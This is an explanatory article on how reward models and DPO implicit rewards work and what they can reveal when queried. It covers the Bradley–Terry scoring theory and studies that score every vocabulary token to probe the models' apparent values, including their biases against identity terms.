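# Using trained reward models to inspect and evaluate language models

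## What a reward model is and why it might be queried after training

A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to grade text instead of writing it. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and a higher number should mean that people would like the answer better. Developers build reward models mainly to train chatbots. During training, a second language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the second model learns to write high-scoring answers more often. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

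Developers usually set the reward model aside once the chatbot is finished. But anyone with a copy can still use it to score any text, so it might serve as evidence of what the training rewarded or as a grader of other models' answers.

### From comparisons to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarises the standard pipeline in three phases. Developers begin with a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on examples of good answers so that it responds to instructions. They then have this model write two answers to each of many prompts, and human labellers mark the one they like better. The two labelled answers to a prompt are called a preference pair. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The better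 answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the worse one vaguely mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff".

The reward model learns from these pairs. Developers often start with a copy of the fine-tuned model and replace its output layer. The original layer turns the model's last internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The new layer turns that state into a single number, which developers read at the token that marks the end of the answer.

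To get numbers out of comparisons, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. Then the probability that a labeller prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The difference is 2, e⁻² is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is about 0.88, so the model predicts that labellers will pick A 88 times in a hundred. Equal scores give 50, and a difference of −2 gives 12.

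Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each pair of answers is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the pair has a much larger effect on the model's weights.

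The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. So a score of 1.3 means nothing on its own, and the comparisons give no basis for ranking an answer to one prompt above an answer to another.

The formula also requires scores to follow a consistent order. If A outscores B and B outscores C, then A must outscore C, even if people comparing A and C directly would prefer C. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, lists several ways real preferences don't fit the formula: they drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular when the choices are complex, and have many dimensions that a single number combines. A reward model's score is a compressed summary of one set of labels, so calling it "human values" overstates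 what it measures.

In the last phase the fine-tuned model becomes the policy: the model that writes the answers and that training pushes towards high scores. The developers keep a frozen copy from before this phase as the reference model. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The full objective is

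$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here π is the policy, y an answer it generates, and π_ref the reference model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of this penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

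A reward model can also improve answers without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, someone draws N answers from a language model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### Training without a reward model, and grading without one

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, with both measured against the reference model. The trained model has no scoring layer, but one can still compute a score from how much more likely it makes an answer than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues derive this score, called the implicit reward, from the objective above. A model with its own scoring layer is called an explicit reward model.

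A judge model is a general language model prompted to grade answers, a practice also known as LLM-as-a-judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms, in which the judge compares two answers and names a winner or a tie, grades a single answer, or grades with the help of a reference solution. The judge writes its verdict as text and can include an explanation. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for such judges, notes that a reward model scores each answer separately, while a pairwise judge receives both together. A generative reward model falls between a reward model and a judge, since developers train it specifically to grade but it writes out its verdict, often after some written reasoning.

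### A proposal to query reward models

By early 2024, DPO and judge models seemed to make explicit reward models largely unnecessary. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a February 2024 essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argued that this was the time to study them more closely. In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the rewards, and researchers regard the environment as the most important part of the problem. In RLHF, the reward model takes the environment's place. Lambert argued that researchers should take advantage of being able to query it about any situation they like, yet the field treated reward models as by-products. The essay is mostly argument, with one small experiment, so its claims need testing.

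A language model used as a judge needs grading instructions, and its verdict may shift with their wording. A reward model mostly doesn't need instructions, since it receives a text and returns a score. But the score still depends on the question being answered, and whoever runs the query has to write that question and the two answers being compared. The scores could therefore easily have some sensitivity to wording too, and the amount would have to be measured.

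The score also takes one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network. Lambert describes this as generating one token, though strictly a model with a scoring layer generates none. He likes the single pass because it avoids the opacity of a computation spread over many tokens, and because nobody has to ask a model for its opinions and reasons, a practice he thinks encourages people to see it as human. However, the score comes without an explanation, and Zheng and colleagues count explanations among the two key benefits of LLM judges. To find out why an answer scored 2.3, a researcher has to score altered versions of it or examine the network's internal computations.

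A reward model's score can also separate slightly better from much better, whereas a pairwise verdict gives only a winner. Lambert sees the same weakness in DPO, which he describes as pushing every pair all the way into good or bad. The contrast is less sharp than he makes it, because the reward model learned from labels that were only "better" or "worse". The size of a gap between scores therefore reflects how consistently answers of one kind beat answers of another, and the labellers never stated how much better any answer was. Lambert recounts in his lecture that Meta tried to supply that information for Llama 2 by adding a margin to the loss that grew with the strength of the labeller's preference. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale. Judges can also give scores when they grade one answer at a time.

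For inspection, the most useful of these claims is probably that a reward model can compare any two texts. A researcher can write two passages that differ in one respect, such as the viewpoint they express, and see which scores higher and by how much. A chatbot might never write either passage, so learning the same thing from its output would take far more work. Lambert wrote that with synthetic data "we can test almost anything". However, the Bradley–Terry formula covers two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers in its training pairs. It is less accurate on other text, which is partly why the KL penalty exists. An auditor who feeds it invented passages has no such penalty to keep them within the range where the model is accurate.

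Lambert's remaining claim is that examining the intermediate products of training helps with accountability, because outsiders can learn something about what the developers rewarded. He wanted to show that reward models encode "a specific notion of reward", and did not expect to find human preferences in them. In 2023, in Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, he had already called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query its reward models, because they were the one part of the pipeline to which outsiders had never had substantive access. A year later, his list of public reward models that people could actually run had about ten entries, none from the top laboratories. He went on to help build RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models. The accountability claim has little force without access to companies' own reward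 models, because a public one that somebody else trained is weak evidence about the one behind a commercial chatbot.

In the long term, Lambert expected generative reward models to become "just as good or better" than reward models with a scoring layer, because so much money was going into generative models generally. He used "generative reward models" loosely enough to include prompted judges. In his later lecture, he still places prompted judges somewhat behind trained reward models on tests of grading, though he notes that they are cheaper to set up and widely used. If his expectation comes true, accuracy will be no reason to keep a reward model. The main reason to query one would then be that the policy was trained against its scores and not the judge's.

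### Scores for an unfinished sentence

In an experiment described in Interconnects, Lambert took an existing reward model from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and used it to score a piece of text after each added word or punctuation mark.

| Added last | Score of the text so far | Change |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.344 | |
| love | 1.152 | −0.192 |
| to | 2.174 | +1.022 |
| walk | −0.385 | −2.559 |
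| the | 0.176 | +0.561 |
| dog | 2.305 | +2.129 |
| , | 1.619 | −0.686 |
| what | −0.201 | −1.820 |
| do | 1.255 | +1.456 |
| you | 2.377 | +1.122 |
| like | 1.179 | −1.198 |
| ? | 1.298 | +0.119 |

The lowest score, −0.385, goes to "I love to walk", even though it is a good sentence. "I love to walk the dog" gets 2.305. The highest score, 2.377, goes to a text that breaks off in the middle of a question, and finishing the question lowers the score to 1.298. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that last gap of 1.08 would mean that people choose the broken-off question over the finished one about three times in four, which is not credible.

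One text and one unnamed model aren't enough to show how common such swings are, and Lambert assumed that companies like Anthropic and Google had much better reward models. But he also said that engineers commonly give truncated answers much less weight in PPO training because the rewards for incomplete answers vary so much, which hints that the problem is general.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on full answers may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. The training loss includes only the scores of complete answers, so it doesn't constrain the scores at earlier tokens. In an extreme example, a model that returns zero at every token before the last, and the correct score at the last, satisfies the loss as well as any other. The theorem concerns what training permits, and a real network's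 scores for partial answers probably aren't random, but training doesn't guarantee that they are meaningful.

Researchers can train a model to score fragments of answers, but they must first decide what the score should mean. Rashid and colleagues cut both answers in a pair short and give each fragment the label of its full answer. With enough data, the gap between two fragments' scores then gives the probability that the first comes from the preferred answer. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead proposes giving a fragment the score of its best possible continuation. The two scores can differ because a poor opening may still have one excellent ending. An ordinary reward model measures neither quantity. Lambert sums up its job as "How good is this whole answer?", so its scores are more reliable for finished answers than for fragments. A word-by-word curve like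 the one above does not show which word was responsible for the score.

### The reward model and the policy

Chatbot users interact with the policy, not the reward model, so a finding about one does not by itself show that the same is true of the other.

Much of the policy's behavior comes from pretraining. In his 2023 essay, Interconnects, Lambert described the reward model as a filter between the base model's knowledge and the user. The KL penalty limits how strongly this filter can act. At the exact optimum of the training objective, the policy's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model writes answer B a thousand times as often as answer A, but A scores 2 points higher. Training multiplies A's odds against B by e², about 7.4, so the policy still writes B about 135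 times as often. Someone who looked only at the reward model would have predicted a preference for A. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the policy writes during training, so an odd score for a text it never writes may have no effect.

Inferring what a reward model rewards from the policy's behavior is just as uncertain. A habit of the policy may come from its pretraining data or fine-tuning examples, even if the reward model doesn't score it higher. Lambert suggested in a 2023 essay that the reward model behind ChatGPT probably mirrored the chatbot's inconsistent moral advice, and he cited a "general technical consensus" that reinforcement learning extracts all the information in the reward model. Both are reasonable guesses, but he offered no experiment to support either.

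To show that a bias in a reward model reached a policy, researchers would have to train policies from the same starting point against reward models with and without the bias, then compare what the policies write. To trace a policy's habit back to its reward model, they would need the reward model that trained that policy and pairs of answers that differ in the habit and as little else as possible.

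## Theory: how reward scores relate to language model probabilities

Training against a reward model changes how likely the policy is to write each answer. If training reaches its optimum, an exact formula relates this change to the reward. Inverting the formula lets one compute reward scores from a language model's probabilities, even if the model has no scoring layer.

### The policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty

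Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula in a few lines. The training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. That divergence is itself an average, over the policy's answers, of log(π/π_ref), so for one prompt x the objective is a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

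Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation with the same solution:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1. This gives a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

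In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big] - \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e^(1/β). This factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, because a smaller β means a weaker penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. An answer with zero probability under the reference model therefore stays at zero, whatever its reward.

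Conventions for β differ. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) write the multiplier as exp(βr), so their β is the inverse of the one here. But their formula for calculating a reward from two models has β in the same place as the formula below.

### Recovering rewards from probabilities

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

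$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Anyone with both models can compute the log ratio. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The implicit reward is β times the log ratio, without the Z(x) term.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 0.1.

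| Answer | Reference probability | Policy probability | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.069 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.069 |

The policy produces A and B equally often, but A has the higher implicit reward because training doubled A's probability and left B's unchanged. The policy's probabilities alone would not show this difference. Even the policy's most likely answer can have a negative implicit reward, for example if training lowered its probability from 0.8 to 0.6.

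Lambert noted in Interconnects that computing a DPO model's reward technically requires keeping track of the model it started from. Using another model as the reference adds a term to every reward, β log(π_ref/π_other), that is unrelated to the preference training. Ranking answers by the policy's probability alone amounts to assuming that they were all equally likely before preference training.

One also needs β to interpret the size of a gap. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.069 between A and B means labellers would pick A about 52 times in a hundred. With β = 1, the same probabilities give a gap of 0.69, and labellers would pick A two times in three. Without β, the ratios still rank the answers to a prompt, but they don't show how strongly people prefer one to another.

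### How DPO uses the formula

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. When Rafailov and colleagues substitute the expression above for each reward, the two β log Z(x) terms cancel, since both answers have the same prompt. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

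Here y_w is the answer the labeller chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with a log ratio in place of the scoring layer's output. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, or 0.693. If a labeller chose A over B, the policy in the table has a loss of 0.659 on that pair.

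Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The size of the push is proportional to the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected answer would win. A pair gets a weight of 0.12 if the chosen answer's implicit reward is 2 points higher, and 0.88 if it is 2 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

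Since the loss depends only on the gap, training can make both answers less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain why this should be common. The average implicit reward over answers drawn from the reference model equals −β times the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy, so this average can never be positive. In the table, it is 0.2 × 0.069 − 0.4 × 0.069, about −0.014. Developers often build the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and the rewards of those answers should then fall on average. In a summarisation experiment with that set-up, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers both fell while the gap between them widened. So a negative implicit reward doesn't mean that people would dislike the answer.

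### What preference data leave undetermined

Labellers compare answers only within a prompt, so Z(x) cancels and their choices contain no information about it. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, among all the reward functions that differ only in this way, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref), and it is the one for which Z(x) equals 1. The rewards in the table satisfy this condition, since 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. Adding 5 to all three would raise Z(x) to e⁵⁰ without changing the policy.

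So the implicit reward has a definite zero point for each prompt, but that zero point comes from an arithmetical convention, not from the labels. Suppose that people's true rewards are 11 and 10 for the two answers to one prompt, and 1 and 0 for the two answers to another. If the reference probabilities match, the implicit rewards match too, although both answers to the first prompt are far better than either answer to the second. An explicit reward model has no better basis for its zero point. Its scores for the two prompts may differ, but the training loss would be the same if they matched.

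Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data. They propose treating the ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result.

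Picking the best of N answers to a prompt and training a policy with a KL penalty both pass this test. Comparing two chatbots by their average score also passes if both answer the same prompts, because each prompt's constant adds equally to both averages. But one can't use the scores to find which prompts a chatbot handles worst, or to set a single cut-off for acceptable answers across all prompts. Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous, so rescaling the scores afterwards can't remove the ambiguity.

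Comparing reward scores across prompts requires an additional assumption. One option is to measure each answer against a baseline answer to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that used a human-written answer as the baseline to stabilise reinforcement learning. This makes scores comparable across prompts only to the extent that the baselines are equally good for every prompt.

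### Any two models define a reward

The algebra applies to any two models, π₁ and π₂, that give non-zero probability to the same answers, even if neither came from preference training. If the reward is defined as β log(π₂/π₁), the formula for the optimum gives π₁ × (π₂/π₁), which is π₂. So π₂ is the optimal policy for that reward, with π₁ as its reference. Christian and colleagues use this to ask what reward would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, even though neither company trained one from the other.

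These rewards also add across training stages. If β stays the same, the reward that leads from a pretrained model to its instruction-tuned version, plus the reward from that version to the final chatbot, equals the reward from the pretrained model to the chatbot. A researcher with all three checkpoints could separate what each stage changed.

However, because such a reward always exists, finding one is not evidence that anyone trained the model with a reward. A model fine-tuned on French text will have an implicit reward that favours French, even if no labeller ever preferred it. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude that any single language model is optimal for some reward over tokens, though that reward may not be smooth or well behaved. It is safer to treat the two-model reward as a description of how the models differ, and to look for separate evidence of what caused the difference.

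The log ratio can also be large for a token that both models would almost never produce. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log ratio is 6.9, ten times that of answer A. Christian and colleagues weight the log ratio by probability so that such tokens count for little.

### Splitting the reward over tokens

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the implicit reward splits into one term per token:

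$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose answers A and B both start with "Yes" and C is simply "No". The reference model then writes "Yes" with probability 0.6 and the policy with probability 0.8, which gives that token a reward of 0.0288. After "Yes", the probability of continuing to A rises from a third to a half, which gives a reward of 0.0405. These rewards add up to A's total of 0.0693. The probability of continuing to B falls from two thirds to a half, which gives a reward of −0.0288, so B's total reward is zero.

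It would be natural to conclude that people like the word "Yes", but that doesn't follow. The 2024 paper proves that at the optimum each term equals

$$r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where s_t is the text so far, a_t is the next token, and V* is the value of an unfinished text, meaning the reward still to be had from there once the KL penalty is taken off. In reinforcement learning this quantity is called an advantage. Labellers might care only about the finished answer, so that "Yes" earns nothing by itself. It would still get 0.0288, because it keeps A within reach and rules out C.

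Comparing finished answers can't show which interpretation is right. If we add any function of the text after a token to that token's score and subtract the same function of the text before it, the changes cancel over a whole answer except for the starting value, which both answers share. This change, called potential shaping, extends the free constant for each prompt to a free constant for each unfinished text.

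Still, DPO's rewards for partial answers have one advantage over those of an explicit reward model, which Rashid and colleagues proved may be arbitrary. The probabilities of all complete answers determine the probability of every opening, so at the optimum the running total of DPO's token rewards has a definite meaning. Whether it keeps that meaning after training on limited data is an empirical question, and the 2024 paper offers only thin evidence. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation and changed an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The token rewards changed at the altered words and barely moved elsewhere. The researchers present this as a qualitative sign and call for a larger study.

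### When the equivalence holds

The proof that DPO and RLHF are equivalent relies on the idealised assumptions that the policy can be any probability distribution and that the reference model gives every answer some probability. Recovering a reward from a trained policy also requires assuming that training reached the optimum. Reinforcement learning only approximates the optimum, so the log ratio for a chatbot trained with PPO partly reflects where training stopped. If every log ratio had moved only halfway to its optimal value, the gaps between implicit rewards would be half their correct size. Uneven progress across answers could also change their ranking.

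Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add another condition, that the optimal policy must give the answers people prefer a higher probability than the alternatives. As they say, it may not. In the earlier example with β = 1, a 2-point advantage for A cut B's lead only from 1,000 to 1 to about 135 to 1. But the condition doesn't seem necessary for the equivalence. The implicit rewards in this example still differ by log(1000/135), which is 2 points in A's favour, as they should. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's own optimum also favours B, and with enough capacity and data, DPO arrives at the same policy. Their result is better taken as a warning that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee a policy that makes the better answer more likely than the worse one.

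A more serious problem is that a real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't produce every distribution over them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the policy can express, and that which function is closest depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

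In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy starts with equal probabilities. Raising its single parameter makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. Labellers usually prefer the first, so DPO raises the parameter, which also makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 10, the probabilities end up at about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the average true reward drops from 2 to 1.97. This happens even with unlimited data that fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. Reinforcement learning on an accurate reward model would lower the parameter. The example proves that such reversals are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are in language models, which have billions of parameters.

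*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on what the reward model and the policy can represent. RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the matching optimum. When the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO still reaches the optimum, while RLHF may learn from a faulty reward model. If both are limited, either method can do better. The paper also finds a difference in data efficiency even without such limits. When only k of d features matter to the reward, DPO's error with n comparisons is at least of the order of d/n, whereas a reward model's error can fall to about k log(d)/n. That advantage assumes a reward-learning method designed to exploit the sparsity, which ordinary reward-model training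 may not do.

The preference data must also include the answers being scored. If labellers compare only A and C from the table, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.04, 0.94 and 0.02, because A is twice as likely as C in both. Under the second policy, B has the highest implicit reward, at 0.085, even though no labeller compared it with another answer.

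*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that with such gaps DPO can return a policy that is arbitrarily bad by the RLHF objective, since the policy may generate answers that the reference model never would. RLHF keeps the policy from drifting that far by applying the KL penalty to the answers it generates during training, but this gives the explicit reward model no more information about B. Scores from either kind of reward can therefore be unreliable for answers unlike any in the training pairs.

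The theory does not determine how explicit and implicit reward models will score new text, even if both fit the training pairs equally well. The equivalence concerns which reward functions the two methods can represent, and many functions fit any finite set of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues raised this as an open question in the original DPO paper. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this by giving both models the same starting model, data and loss, so that only the calculation of the score differed. The explicit model takes a weighted sum of the language model's last internal state, while the implicit model uses a ratio of token probabilities. In their experiments, that difference alone made the two generalise differently.

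## Scoring every one-word answer to find a reward model's values

Researchers who write fifty test answers to find out what a reward model values can easily miss a preference that nobody thought to look for. But if the answer has to be a single token, there are few enough possible answers to score them all.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models using a method called exhaustive token search. They chose a question that invites a short answer and reveals what the answerer values, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They took the idea from a programmer who had argued for testing mathematical functions on all four billion possible floating-point numbers. The search produced about 128,000 scores for each model built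 on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for each built on Google's Gemma 2. Most tokens are hopeless answers, since a vocabulary also contains word fragments, bits of computer code, emoji and blank space.

Nine of the ten reward models were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. The tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Six were built on Llama and four on Gemma, but none of the reward models themselves came from a major laboratory.

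### Two models from one developer

Two of the ten came from a single developer, who trained both on the same preference data. One started from Gemma 2 2B and the other from Llama 3.2 3B. These are some of the tokens near each end of their rankings, leaving out slurs and repeats that differ only in capitals or spacing:

| | Gemma-based model | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | LOVE (4.56), felicity (4.47), sonder (4.22), Wonder (4.19), HOPE (4.16) | freedom (3.36), LOVE (3.25), LIFE (3.20), CONNECTION (2.97), imagination (2.84) |
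| Low scores | massacres (−9.31), ransomware (−9.38), murdering (−9.44), murderers (−9.50), Hitler (−9.50) | _checks (−10.87), (struct (−10.93), .startswith (−11.00), jihadists (−11.06), .assertFalse (−11.43) |

The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 to mean the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Hardly anyone would have included it in a list of test answers.

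Christian and colleagues see a more individualistic and active picture of human value in the Llama-based model, which also scores "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. They describe the Gemma-based model's highest-scoring words as more emotional and interdependent. The lowest-scoring answers differ even more. The Gemma-based model's are violent words, slurs and profanity, while most of the Llama-based model's are fragments of code. The researchers suggest that training for harmlessness affected the Gemma-based model more, and training for helpfulness the Llama-based one. But both models learned from the same preference data, so the difference seems more likely to come from the base models.

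The contrast between love and freedom is also smaller than the rankings suggest. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scores 0.11 points higher than "LOVE", which under the Bradley–Terry formula means labellers would pick "freedom" about 53% of the time. Lower-case "love" scores only 2.28, so the gap between "LOVE" and "love" is larger than the gap between "freedom" and "LOVE". A single pair of tokens is therefore weak evidence about values, and averages over many words and many wordings of the question are more trustworthy.

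### Skewed scores and the worst thing ever

The ten models score on very different scales. One averages −30.4 across the shared tokens, and another averages 0.03 with almost no spread. Comparisons between models therefore have to use ranks.

All ten distributions have a positive skew, meaning that most tokens get low scores and a few get much higher ones. The skewness ranges from 0.07, which is nearly symmetrical, to 1.76. Christian and colleagues think the skew may suit RLHF, where distinctions among high-scoring answers matter most. A simpler explanation is that any vocabulary contains many bad answers to the question and only a few good ones.

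In a more informative analysis, they matched tokens to AFINN-111, a list that rates the emotional tone of words from −5 to 5. Positive words scored higher, as expected. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose faster with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones.

When the question asked for "the worst thing ever", negative words got the high scores. On average, the models also distinguished more finely among negative words than among positive ones, although only five of the ten models showed this. Christian and colleagues compare it with an experiment in which people tended to pick a holiday with striking merits and drawbacks over a blander one, whether they were asked which they preferred or which to cancel. They suspect that asking labellers which answer is better, and never which is worse, leaves reward models less sensitive to degrees of harm. They didn't test this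 by collecting labels for the same pairs with both questions, and an effect in half the models is weak evidence for it.

Many tokens also score poorly as answers to both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", score well on both. A low score for "greatest thing ever" may therefore mean that a model treats the word as bad, or only that it treats the word as a poor answer to either question. Asking both questions helps distinguish these cases.

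Common words tend to score higher than rare ones. Word frequency predicted higher scores in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could account for this, so Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment. The effect was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Sentiment therefore seems to explain much of the original effect for the positive questions, but it is a weaker explanation for "worst". Christian and colleagues treat the preference for common words as a "mere-exposure effect", after the human tendency to like what is familiar, and suspect that it comes from pretraining.

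### Identity groups and a comparison with human rankings

Words for gay people are among the ten lowest-scoring tokens in the Llama-based model above, and a word for Black people is near the bottom of the Gemma-based model's ranking. Christian and colleagues suggest that identity terms appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of preference data, so a reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. Researchers had already found this in hate-speech detectors, which flagged harmless sentences that mentioned Muslims or mosques. A small hint of the same effect is that the Gemma-based model gives "pathologist" exactly the same score as the word for Black people. Neither word refers to anything bad, but both may often appear near words that do.

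This explanation remains a guess, because the training data are too poorly documented to check it. The low scores are also hard to interpret on their own. In a separate search over two-token answers, a word for Jewish people was among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions. An answer that names an ethnic or religious group as the worst thing ever should score low, and the name of any group would be an odd answer for the greatest thing ever. But the penalty applies to both questions, and a policy trained on these scores might learn to avoid mentioning the group.

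Human rankings are a better standard of comparison. The website EloEverything shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks, "Which do you rank higher?" Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these comparisons by 12,515 users, covering about 7,500 people, things and concepts. They had the ten reward models score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

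They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between a reward model and the users' ranking averaged 0.29, with a range from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, that means a model and the users agree on about 64 pairs in a hundred, when chance would give 50. Tau between two reward models averaged 0.55, or about 77 pairs in a hundred. The models therefore agree with each other more than with the users, but they still differ a lot. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

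Agreement was lower at the bottom of the human ranking (0.08 for the last hundred items) than at the top (0.19 for the first hundred). The users ranked the Holocaust last, and most models placed it substantially higher.

| Item | Human rank | Average model rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
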